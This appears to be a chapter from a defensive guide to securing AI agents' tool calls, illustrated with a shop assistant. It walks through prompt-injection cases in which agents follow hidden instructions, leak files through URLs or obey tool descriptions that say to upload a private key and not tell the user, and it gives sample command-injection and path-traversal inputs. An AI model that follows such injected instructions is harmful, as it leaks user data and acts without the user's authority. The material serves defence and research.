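### What a passing check proves

If a validator accepts an argument, the argument has the declared type and shape, and satisfies any further limits that the schema contains and the validator enforces. The validator looks only at the text of the call. It knows nothing about the shop's orders, files or network. Before a tool acts on an argument, four questions need answers:

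- Is the argument well formed?
- Is its value within safe limits?
- Does it refer to what we think it refers to?
- Is this caller allowed to use it?

Whether the caller is allowed depends on who is asking, which the argument can't establish. The shop's assistant can illustrate the other three. Suppose it also has `read_manual(path)`, which returns a text file from a folder of product manuals, and `install_package(name)`, which adds a Python package for drawing charts. The teapot cost 24 euros.

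| Tool call | Well formed? | Within safe limits? | Refers to the intended thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund("48213", 240)` | Yes | No, the order cost 24 euros | Yes |
| `read_manual("../accounts/march.csv")` | Yes | Yes, it is a short string | No, the file is outside the folder |
| `fetch_url("http://10.0.0.5/")` | Yes | Yes, it is a short web address | No, it is a machine inside the shop |
| `install_package` with a name the model made up | Yes | Yes | There is no such package until somebody registers one |

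### An argument pasted into a shell command

Whether a tool argument is well formed depends on which program reads it. A JSON validator checking for a string accepts almost anything between quotation marks. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, has its own grammar and may treat some characters in that same string as instructions.

Suppose the developer adds `search_manuals(keyword)` and implements it by pasting the keyword after `grep -r`, a command that searches files. The model supplies this keyword:

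`teapot; echo PINEAPPLE`

A shell treats the semicolon as the end of a command, so it searches for "teapot" and then runs a second command, which prints PINEAPPLE. This is command injection, and it lets whoever wrote the text after the semicolon run commands with the tool's permissions. A schema pattern that permits only letters and digits would prevent it, but would also reject a search for "salt & pepper set".

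Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes this flaw in aws-mcp-server, which lets an assistant run Amazon's command-line program. The server checked only that the command began with `aws` and did not directly call certain critical services. Researchers at the security firm put an encoded instruction in a comment in a Python file. When a developer referred to that file in Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, the model decoded the instruction, which was to add a second command to every later call of the tool. The developer then asked for a list of storage buckets. Cursor displayed the call for approval, but it began as the developer would expect, and Snyk thinks most people would have approved it.

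The attack depended partly on luck, because the file in the project entered the prompt only if the developer referred to it by name. The maintainer's first fix missed some of the vulnerable code, which Snyk then pointed out.

An advisory copied by GCVE describes a flaw in an MCP server for SSH, a protocol for controlling remote computers. On Windows, the server started the SSH program through the shell so that Windows could find it, and the shell parsed every argument again, including host names and file paths. The server runs on the user's own machine and accepts no network connections, but according to the advisory, "the LLM driving it is not trusted", because any web page or email the model reads can steer the arguments it sends. GitLab's *CVE-2026-7446* (2026) lists six functions in another MCP server, mcp-server-semgrep, where an argument led to command injection.

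The fix is to avoid the shell. An advisory in OSV, a public vulnerability database, recommends that Node.js developers replace `exec`, which passes a line of text to a shell, with `execFile`, which starts one named program and gives it each argument as a separate value. Like a parameterised query, this keeps the input separate from the command, so the semicolon reaches `grep` as part of the search term and no shell interprets it.

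The program still interprets its own arguments. Many programs treat a value that starts with a hyphen as an option, and some options write files or start other programs. Many programs also treat a double hyphen as the end of the options, so the developer should put one before any value the model supplies.

### A refund larger than the order

The page that the customer linked to might say that the teapot cost 240 euros. If the model uses that figure, `refund` receives an order number that exists and a valid amount. A fixed maximum wouldn't help much, because it would have to allow refunds for the shop's 400-euro coffee machine. The right limit is in the order record, which a schema can't look up.

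AWS recommends several layers of checks for this reason. Constrained decoding enforces the form of the arguments. Code in front of the tool checks ranges and lengths, and AWS would also use it to check how fields relate to each other and whether they match facts outside the call. A policy at the gateway, the server that all tool calls pass through, can hold fixed business rules such as a ceiling on any payment, which a manager can change without anyone touching the tool. But the check against this particular order belongs in `refund`, next to the code that pays.

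The function should also subtract what the shop has already paid back before comparing the amount with the price, because two refunds of 20 euros can each be within the price and together exceed it. If two calls arrive at the same moment, both can pass this check before either refund is recorded, so the check and the payment have to happen in one database transaction. The function should reject zero and negative amounts, in case the payment service treats a negative refund as a charge. It should also count in whole cents, because a model that confuses cents with euros is wrong by a factor of a hundred, even without an attacker.

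Most of this is simpler if the model doesn't supply an amount. The assistant names the damaged item, and the application works out what the customer paid for it.

### A path that leaves its folder

`read_manual` puts the folder's name in front of whatever path it receives. In a path, two dots mean "the folder above", so `/srv/manuals/../accounts/march.csv` points to `/srv/accounts/march.csv`, and the assistant reads the shop's accounts. Security people call this path traversal.

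Snyk found an even simpler version of this flaw in markdownify-mcp, a server that converts files to Markdown. One of its tools opened any path it received, so an attack didn't need "../" sequences. The researchers connected the server to an agent running GPT-4o mini, which also had a separate tool for fetching web pages. When a user asked for a page that contained hidden instructions, the agent followed them. It read a system file and sent the contents to the researchers' server by adding them to a URL and fetching it.

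Rejecting any path that contains two dots, a natural first attempt, doesn't block every path out of the folder. A path can also start from the top of the disk, as in Snyk's case. Some programs decode special characters after the check, so the check misses encoded dots. A symbolic link, a file that points to another file, can lead out of the folder without any dots.

These are all spellings of one location, and the operating system can resolve every dot and link to produce a single full path, called the canonical form. The tool should compute that path and check that it lies inside the manuals folder, comparing whole folder names because `/srv/manuals-old` also begins with `/srv/manuals`. If an outsider can change files in the folder, a link might change between the check and the read, so it is better to use a single operating-system call that opens the file only if the path stays inside the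 folder.

The July 2026 release of MCP deprecates Roots, a feature that let a client tell a server which folders to work in. It suggests passing folders through tool parameters, resource addresses or server configuration instead. If the folder is meant as a security limit, it should be set in the server's configuration. When the permitted folder is a tool parameter, the model writes both the limit and the path, so an attacker who can steer the path can also steer the limit.

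### A URL that points inside the network

`fetch_url` runs on the shop's server, so its requests come from inside the shop's network, where machines often accept requests from one another without a password. If the "photo" in the customer's ticket is at `http://10.0.0.5/`, an address in a range reserved for private networks, the tool retrieves a page that the customer could not have reached. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The page's text enters the prompt, and some of it may end up in the email to the customer.

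Snyk also found SSRF in markdownify-mcp, in a function that fetched any URL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a version that is easier to miss, in which the tool expects an identifier, such as an event number, but also follows a URL if the model supplies one instead. A developer may not think of such a tool as fetching web pages.

The obvious defence is to read the URL and reject private addresses. This stops `http://10.0.0.5/`, but the text of a URL doesn't determine where the request goes:

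- A URL usually contains a name, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into a numeric address. The owner of a domain decides what its names translate to, and can point a harmless-looking name at 10.0.0.5.
- The application may look up the name, find a public address and approve it. If the HTTP library then looks the name up again to connect, the owner can give a different answer. This trick is known as DNS rebinding.
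- A public server can answer with a redirect to an internal address, and many HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically.

The check therefore has to happen when the tool connects. The tool looks up the name once, rejects the request if any of the resulting addresses is private or otherwise reserved, and connects to the address it checked, without looking up the name again. It checks each redirect as a new URL. Since code like this is easy to get slightly wrong, the shop should also run the tool on a machine that has no route to the internal network.

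The MCP release fixes a similar weakness in the validator. A JSON Schema can refer to another schema at a web address, and Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids implementations from fetching such external references automatically. Otherwise, a stranger's tool definition could make the shop's software send requests before anyone had called the tool.

In Snyk's test, the system file left in the text of a URL. An SSRF check won't stop data from leaving this way if the attacker's server has a public address.

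### A package name that the model made up

Programs download ready-made packages from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When models write code, they sometimes name packages that don't exist. Anyone can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore ask a model many programming questions, collect the names it invents, and publish malware under them, a practice known as slopsquatting.

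This is the hard case because nobody has to tamper with the shop's prompt. The staff member asked an honest question, the documents were clean, and the model made an ordinary mistake. The argument is a valid string and a valid package name, and once the attacker registers that name, it refers to a real package.

The baseline comes from Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025), who generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names in total.

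Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, and collected 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has gone, at least among the strongest. The lowest rate, 3.63%, was slightly above the 3.59% that Spracklen and colleagues found for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in their study. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, partly because they counted correct code as an error when a package's import name differed from its registry name. Churilov removed those cases and checked the remaining names against the live registries.

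All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered just one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Real attacks seem rarer than this overlap might suggest. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep them from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

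These rates don't apply directly to every assistant. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the rates too low. An agent that can search a registry may invent fewer names. Small models that people run on their own computers may do worse. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested local coding models and found rates of up to 10% on routine tasks and 40% to 73% on prompts designed to provoke invented names.

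Checking that a package exists in the registry catches an invented name only until someone registers it. If an attacker registers the name for malware, the package passes the check. Raj and Sahu add a classifier that uses ten features of each package's name and registry entry. With both layers, 76% of runs produced code without invented packages. That is useful to a programmer who reviews the code, but too weak for a tool that installs packages without human approval. For `install_package`, the shop needs a list of packages that a person has approved, each with a fixed version and a hash, which is a fingerprint of the exact file.

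### Narrow tools and server-side lists

The approved list works because the model no longer supplies a name for the outside world to interpret. It chooses among things the shop has already identified. Most of the assistant's other tools can work the same way:

| Broad tool | Narrow replacement | What the application supplies or checks |
|---|---|---|
| `refund(order_id, amount)` | `refund_item(item_number)` | Takes the order from the open ticket; calculates the price paid, less earlier refunds |
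| `read_manual(path)` | `read_manual(product_number)` | Looks up the file in the product table |
| `fetch_url(url)` | `open_ticket_link(link_number)` | Copies the URL from the ticket; checks the address at each connection |
| `install_package(name)` | `load_package(package_number)` | Installs the approved version and compares its hash |

`open_ticket_link` shows the benefit most clearly. Ordinary code extracts and numbers the links in the customer's message, and the model passes only a number, such as 1, to the tool. The model can't add another customer's address to a URL because it never writes the URL. The address check is still necessary because the customer chose the link.

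Constrained decoding enforces this kind of choice well because a schema can list the permitted values. But a list that changes with every ticket would need a new schema each time, and AWS warns that compiling one can take about 90 seconds. It is easier to let the schema permit the numbers 1 to 20 for every ticket and have the tool reject any number past the end of the current list.

Identifiers of this sort are becoming more common. The July 2026 release of MCP removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember a shopping basket between calls now gives the model an identifier to pass back as an ordinary argument. Model Context Protocol recommends identifiers that reveal no internal structure. It also describes an identifier as "a name, not a capability", meaning that on a server where users log in, knowing the identifier should not by itself give access to the basket.

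The application must also act on the same value it checked. The July release requires the tool's name in the header of each web request as well as in the body, so that a gateway can route the request without reading the body. If the two names differed, the gateway could approve one tool while the server ran another, so servers have to reject such requests. For the same reason, a tool that checks a path or URL should open the resolved path or connect to the address it looked up.

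Narrow tools limit what the assistant can do. With `refund_item`, it can no longer offer 5 euros for a chipped lid, so a staff member has to enter such amounts in a form. That is probably an acceptable trade-off for a shop, but a programming assistant limited to 20 approved packages would annoy its users. The model can also still choose the wrong item from a correct list, and a persuasive ticket can get it to refund an undamaged teapot in full.

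## The assumption that a tool call carries the user's authority

When `refund_item` receives an item number, nothing in the call shows who wanted the refund. The tool pays because the call arrived in the usual place and the usual format, and the developer assumes that a staff member must be behind it. That assumption combines three claims:

- The call came from the model.
- The model was acting for this user.
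- This user may do this.

Each can be false while the other two hold, as these cases from the shop show.

| What happens | From the model? | For this user? | May this user do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A staff member edits the request her browser sends and inserts a refund call, so the model never runs | No | Yes | Yes |
| The photo page tells the model to refund a second order, and the model does it | Yes | No | Yes |
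| A trainee without refund rights asks for a refund, and the model does as he asks | Yes | Yes | No |

The top case can do harm, even though the staff member could have asked the assistant for the same refund. The shop keeps its refund policy in the system prompt, so a call that skips the model also skips the policy.

### Tool calls that no model wrote

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of a company named Stealth, presented a pattern of flaws they call CoreBreak. According to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, they found it in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel. In each product, the code that runs tools accepted data formatted like a tool call without checking that a model had produced it. The details of the flaw and what an attacker needs to exploit it differ considerably between products.

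Amazon Bedrock AgentCore runs agents for AWS's customers. A program sends it a list of messages, which it normally passes to the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that if the last message contained a tool call, the service could run the named tool directly. The attacker had to be an authenticated user and could reach only the tools configured for that agent. AWS's servers now reject a tool call in the last message before it reaches the agent's loop. The fix was in place by July 31, and customers don't have to do anything.

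The researchers say that AWS built this part of the service on Strands, its open-source agent library. The Python version of Strands still had a similar shortcut on August 5, when The Hacker News checked the code. A developer had proposed removing it in April, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. Instead, Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns that whoever writes such a tool call "chooses the tool and its arguments outright", and tells developers to build the message history from their own application's records. A Strands application is exposed if it lets outsiders supply structured messages or change stored ones, for example by having the browser send back the whole conversation with each request.

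Ingber and Ivgi report that AWS considers this the customer's responsibility. That is reasonable if developers know that a message list can start a tool, but many probably think of the list as a transcript.

For applications that must accept conversation history from outside, Strands Agents offers a function that strips tool calls from the end of the message list. It has to repeat the step because removing one message can expose another tool call. The function leaves forged tool results in place. If a customer could insert a false `get_order` result with a price of 240 euros for the teapot, the model would treat it as the shop's own data.

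Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a developer mark a tool as needing a person's confirmation. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) describes how an attacker who could insert events into a session's history could forge that confirmation. ADK didn't check that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. A forged approval could therefore start an action that the model had never proposed. Google rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists 2.5.0 as the version that fixes it.

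The same release fixed another flaw, in ADK's optional mode for resuming interrupted work. ADK had accepted function calls inside messages written by the user and could run them as if the model had issued them. It now rejects those calls.

Vercel's packages for connecting applications to two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, had a flaw in how they authorized tool calls. The agent works in a sandbox, and a relay passes its tool calls to the host computer, where tools may look up secrets or deploy software. The relay accepted a request from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Whoever starts a process chooses its command line, so a malicious package running in the sandbox could include that path and use the host's tools.

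NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* covers the Codex package, although its description mistakenly names the OpenCode package. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) covers OpenCode. An attack needed Linux, an active session with at least one tool on the host, and hostile code already in the sandbox. Vercel's new relay accepts each request only once, and only if it matches the name and input of a tool call the model has just made.

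The Hacker News describes the same control in all three fixes, but the fixes differ in how much they prove. AWS closed one path through which a caller could insert a tool call. Google compares an approval with the call recorded in the history, so the check is only as reliable as the history. Vercel's relay checks each request against an observed event from the model, which is the most direct evidence of the three. None of the advisories mentions whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes.

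Vercel also added signed approvals to its SDK after a separate finding in June that a client could forge approvals. The server uses a secret key to compute a code (an HMAC) from the approval and recomputes it when the approval comes back. A client without the key can't produce a valid code for a different action. Developers have to switch signing on.

For the shop, a signature should cover the tool's name, all its arguments, the ticket, the staff member's identity and an expiry time. If it covers only the words "refund approved", the staff member's browser can attach it to any refund.

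### Saved state that comes back with more authority

A refund that needs a manager's approval may wait overnight, so the application has to save the agent's state and reload it in the morning. The loading code usually trusts that state because the application saved it.

LangGraph, a library from the makers of LangChain, saves an agent's state after each step with a component called a checkpointer. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, combined two flaws in it to run commands on the server:

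1. An application lets users search past checkpoints by labels, such as a user's name or a step number. LangGraph passed the value of each label to the SQLite database separately, as it should, but pasted the label's name into the query. An attacker who could choose the name could therefore rewrite the query (CVE-2025-67644).
2. The rewritten query returned an extra row with contents of the attacker's choice. It looked like a saved checkpoint, though nobody had ever saved it.
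3. LangGraph turned the row back into Python objects. Its storage format let a checkpoint name a Python function and an argument, and the loader called that function (CVE-2026-28277).

A related flaw, CVE-2026-27022, put the same kind of query injection in the version for Redis, another database.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) treats the loading flaw as a matter of defence in depth because an attacker must first be able to write to the checkpoint store. Porat's attack doesn't need that access, because the query itself produces the false checkpoint and the store never changes. The separate severity scores, which The Hacker News (2026) gives as 7.3, 6.8 and 6.5, don't reflect the effect of combining the flaws in this way.

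Check Point, the security firm where Porat works, says the attack affects self-hosted LangGraph applications that use SQLite or Redis and let users control the search labels. LangChain's managed service uses PostgreSQL and isn't affected. LangChain fixed the SQLite injection in December 2025, about three weeks after the report, which broke the attack chain. It fixed the other two flaws by March 2026.

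LangChain had a different fault that needed no false row. It saves its own objects as dictionaries with a reserved key, which marks them for the loader to rebuild. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the saving functions didn't escape that key when it occurred in ordinary data, so the loader could turn a user's data into an object. With the default settings of the time, the loader could then insert a secret from the server's environment variables, where many applications keep their access keys. It could also create other LangChain objects with settings that the attacker chose, though only from approved packages.

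Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, a copy of LangChain's advisory, identifies metadata fields in the model's response as the most common attack route, because prompt injection can influence them. An attacker who uses this route doesn't need access to the storage, because the application saves the model's output itself and then trusts that output when loading it back. LangChain's fix escapes the key, restricts which classes the loader may create, and turns off secret loading by default.

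A later entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026), describes older LangChain functions that still rebuilt too many kinds of object from run data. An application is exposed only if it accepts structured data from outsiders, keeps that structure in the run, and uses one of the affected functions. An attacker can then have text rebuilt as an assistant or system message and stored in the chat history. In the shop, a sentence from a customer's ticket could appear in the chat history the next day labelled as the shop's own policy. An application that reduces each ticket to a plain string before calling LangChain is unlikely to have this problem.

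Signing the saved state stops an outsider from altering a pending refund while it is stored, but it wouldn't have fixed the LangChain flaws, because the application would have signed the hostile data along with the rest. The loader should also accept only plain values, such as strings and numbers, and look up the refund again in the shop's database before paying.

### Hardy's compiler

Suppose that the call did come from the model and nobody touched the saved state. The tool still has to decide whose permissions apply.

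In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in its system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could choose the file for its debugging output, and one customer named the file with the billing records, which was in the same folder. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

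The compiler used its own authority to write the statistics, and it should have used the customer's to write the debugging output. But when it asked the operating system to open a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning that someone without its legitimate authority can get it to use that authority for them.

The compiler could have protected the bills by checking the file name, but its developers would have needed a rule for every sensitive file. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and couldn't have given it one for the billing file because the customer didn't have one.

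### One service account for every customer

Now suppose the shop puts its assistant in a chat window for customers. Any customer may ask about their order, so the developer gives the assistant a single service account (a login for a program) that can read every order. A customer with order 48213 types, "Where is order 48214?" The model calls `get_order(order_id="48214")`, the database checks the service account's permissions and returns the order, and the assistant gives the customer a stranger's address.

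This needs no prompt injection or mistake by the model, which passed on exactly what the customer typed. The same flaw is common in websites, where a visitor can change the number at the end of a web address and see somebody else's invoice. The flaw is easier to miss in a chat window because the number isn't visible in an address bar and the assistant seems to have identified the user.

A system prompt telling the model to discuss only the customer's own orders wouldn't be enough to protect other customers' orders. Pedro and colleagues got past such a rule by claiming to be another user. Long random order numbers wouldn't be enough either, since customers forward their confirmation emails.

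The remedy is to take the customer's identity from the login and check it where the data is:

1. The customer logs in, and the application creates a session that records her customer number.
2. The model calls `get_order` with an order number only. The tool has no argument for the customer.
3. The application adds the customer number from the session, in code that the model can't influence.
4. The tool asks the database for an order with this order number *and* this customer number. For order 48214, the answer is that no such order exists.

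An even stricter version gives the tool a short-lived credential issued for this customer, and the database enforces her permissions. If the tool's query omits a condition, it still can't expose anyone else's order. This is close to Hardy's capability, since the authority to read comes with the request and the assistant doesn't hold it permanently.

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends passing both the agent's identity and the user's along the chain, and checking every tool call against a policy before it runs. It places these measures on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, an agent has blanket access and decides for itself what it may do. At the second, each agent has its own account with permissions limited to the tools it needs. That is an improvement, but it wouldn't help the customer in order 48214, because the chat assistant needs `get_order` and its account can still read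 every order. A gateway that refuses everything by default and includes identity in its rules appears only at the fourth level.

Per-user permissions protect the staff version of the assistant much less. A staff member may refund any order, so a refund prompted by the photo page passes every check of her permissions. AWS recommends that a person review high-risk actions and that the gateway limit how many calls an agent can make, which would at least slow down a ticket that triggers a hundred refunds. To reject even one such refund, the shop has to find out whether it came from the staff member's request or from something the model read.

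### Tool descriptions that steer the choice

The model also reads the descriptions of its tools, and the shop may not have written all of them. Developers install tools from public collections, and each tool's description goes into the prompt, but the model never sees the code. In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the description a trust boundary because the model relies on it entirely when choosing a tool, yet nothing guarantees that it matches what the tool does.

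In an explicit attack, the tool's description contains instructions for the model. One example is a tool that uploads a file with a short note. Its description tells the model to read the user's private login key first, pass it as the note, and not mention this to the user. The resulting call fits the schema, and the user is allowed to read the key and to upload files, but never asked for the two together.

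An implicit attack contains no instructions to detect. The tool's description praises the tool in words that make a model more likely to pick it. Ye and colleagues give a real example involving two services that supply programming documentation, Context7 and Exa. In its description, Exa promised the "highest quality" and strongly encouraged models to use the tool for anything related to code, so a model could call it even when the user had asked for Context7 by name. This may be ordinary marketing rather than an attack, but it sends the user's request to a company the user didn't choose, and a paid tool could run up a bill in the same way.

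Filters that look for injected instructions can't catch a description that exaggerates what a tool can do. The *TRUSTDESC* system therefore ignores the supplied description and writes a new one from the tool's code. It extracts the code the tool can reach, removes the comments, has a model describe what the code does, and runs test tasks to check each claim. On 208 tasks with 52 tools, agents succeeded 4.3% more often on average with the new descriptions than with the originals. Each description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds to generate.

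The results against bad tools are more mixed. Ye and colleagues made inferior copies of tools and let them compete for selection. With the new descriptions, models chose copies with one main function disabled 18.8% of the time, copies with two disabled 14.5% of the time, and copies without their security checks 41.6% of the time. A missing check is harder to notice in a description than a missing function. When attackers put misleading names into the code itself, between 44.7% and 67.4% of attempts succeeded over 15 rounds. They interpret the lack of an upward trend as a sign of resilience, but those success rates are too high to rely on that resilience for a tool that moves money.

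The method also needs the source code, which the shop may not have for a tool that runs on someone else's server. For a handful of tools, a developer can read the code and write the descriptions by hand. AWS recommends registering each tool with a fixed version, a security review and an expiry date for the review. The registered version should include the description, because changing one sentence of it can alter what the assistant does as much as changing the code can.

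### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and ETH Zurich published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tries to preserve the connection between an action and the user's request. It leaves the model as easy to fool as before and limits what a fooled model can affect. Suppose a staff member writes, "Refund the damaged item in this ticket and email the customer":

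1. One model sees this request and the list of tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that gets the ticket, finds the damaged item, refunds it and sends an email.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. To find the item, it gives the ticket to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value of the requested type, here an item number.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their labels.
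4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels of the arguments with a policy that the shop has written.

A sentence in the ticket asking for a second refund can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw that sentence. The ticket can still make the second model return the wrong item number. The number's label shows that it came from the customer, and the policy can require the item to belong to that customer's order.

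The reader labels protect against leaks. If the email includes another customer's address, its text inherits a label that allows only that customer and the staff to read it, and the interpreter blocks any attempt to send it to anyone else. Separating the two models wouldn't be enough to stop such a leak, since a program can follow the steps the user wanted and still send data to someone who shouldn't see it.

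The drawback is that this design can't handle requests like the one the staff member originally typed, "deal with this one". A model that can't read the ticket can't choose between a refund, a replacement and an apology, so it can't write the program. Staff would have to state what they want, and for some tickets deciding that is most of the work.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks with injections planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks (67% in the paper's first version) with what they call provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. A loss of seven percentage points is small for a defence that doesn't depend on recognising attacks, but it is an average over the benchmark's tasks, and a job made up mainly of vague requests would lose more.

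"Provable" here means that the interpreter enforces the policies whatever the attacker writes. The proof doesn't show that the policies are right, and somebody has to write one for each tool. Ye and colleagues note that accurate policies remain hard to specify for tool use in general. If a policy doesn't settle whether to allow a call, CaMeL can ask the user, but approval helps only if the user sees the true action and has reason to doubt it. The design also can't stop a ticket from making a summary false if the summary goes only to people who are allowed to read it.

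Later designs are meant to recover some of the lost flexibility. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe Fides, in which the agent still plans one step at a time. Untrusted content stays hidden behind a variable name until the agent needs to read it. Once it does, its whole context is labelled untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from then on. After reading the ticket, the assistant could still draft a reply for a staff member to check, but it could no longer issue a refund by itself.

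*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), by Foerster and colleagues, applies the original idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent's next action depends on what it sees, so the planner has to write out in advance what to do for each screen that might appear. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker who controlled part of the screen could also change which of the planned branches the agent took. In the shop example, a web page couldn't add a refund to the plan, but it could lead the agent to issue one if the plan already included that option.

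## The assumption that the model will refuse harmful instructions

The controls described so far assume that an attacker can fool the model. A developer could fairly object that this is out of date. Prompt injection does harm only if the model follows the injected text, and the companies that make models now train them to ignore it. The attacks on the job-listing chatbot worked on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. If a 2026 model almost never follows instructions on a stranger's web page, perhaps its output deserves some trust. The shop trusts its human staff with refunds even though they sometimes fall for a convincing lie.

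Good evidence supports this view. In 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques like those from the job-listing study on newer models, and none worked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, a news report on the model Anthropic released in July 2026, cites a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

### Current rates of resistance

OpenAI uses adversarial training to make its models resist prompt injection. An automated attacker called GPT-Red writes injections, and the model learns to withstand them while still finishing the legitimate task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 96.23% of indirect injections and its successor, Astra, withstood 99.79%. Because GPT-Red is also used in training, the improvement may partly reflect how well Astra learned to resist that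 one attacker.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also describes two safeguards outside the model. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode, available in some products, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

Both companies also report results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan developed from a public competition to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, describe the competition. The attacks try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The table shows these results, along with Anthropic's results from its own browser test and from tests using Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The Claude figures are for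 models that reason before they answer.

| Model | Attacks | Attempts allowed | Safeguards outside the model | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 / 15 | None | 0.2% / 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 / 15 | Any that the public service applies | 3.1% / 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
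| Claude Opus 5 | Shade, coding | 200 per scenario | None | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Shade, coding | 200 per scenario | Probes | 0.18% of attempts; 4 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Shade, operating a computer | 200 per scenario | None | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Human experts, browser | 10 per scenario | None | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | Anthropic |
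| Claude Opus 5 | Human experts, browser | 10 per scenario | Auto mode | 0% of attempts; 0 of 129 scenarios | Anthropic |

These rates are low and have fallen fast. Attackers succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts against Opus 4.8, which came out two months before Opus 5. The zero rate reported by The Decoder is for Opus 5 with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios.

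The coding result also looks different depending on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Only about one attempt in 180 succeeded, but almost a third of the scenarios had at least one success, and a single success may be enough for an attacker.

Results from different tests are hard to compare because the same model can score differently on each. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts is 20.0% on the smaller Gray Swan set and 27.0% on the larger one, which OpenAI used for Astra. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%.

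Even the ranking of models can reverse from one test to another. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three variants, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average failure rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna in OpenAI's own indirect prompt-injection tests. On the Gray Swan attacks, Anthropic found failure rates of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna within 15 attempts. A team that chose Luna based on OpenAI's tests would have the variant that the Gray Swan attacks hijacked most often.

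### AgentDojo, and attackers who adapt

An assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. AgentDojo, the benchmark CaMeL's designers used to test it, therefore scores agents on usefulness as well as security, with tasks that take several rounds of interaction (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*).

Suppose a staff member asks the assistant to refund the teapot, and the linked photo page contains an instruction to write PINEAPPLE. There are four possible outcomes. The assistant can pay the refund and ignore the instruction, which is what the shop wants. It can pay the refund and also write PINEAPPLE, in which case the attack has worked despite a perfect task score. It can write PINEAPPLE and not pay the refund. Or it can do neither, which is secure but leaves the staff member to handle the refund.

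DataFilter, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, shows why attack success and usefulness scores both matter. It is a small model that removes injected instructions from outside text before the main model reads it. It also considers the user's request when deciding what to remove, because deleting every instruction would remove text the agent should be able to read, such as an email in AgentDojo that contains someone's to-do list for the week. Across three benchmarks, DataFilter cut average attack success from over 40% to about 2% and reduced usefulness by about 1%.

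That 2% figure is for a fixed set of attacks. On AgentDojo, Wang and colleagues tried four ways of wording an injection and counted the most successful one, which is stricter than taking an average. But they left out attacks that a program optimises against its target, and they say the most advanced of these can break every existing defence.

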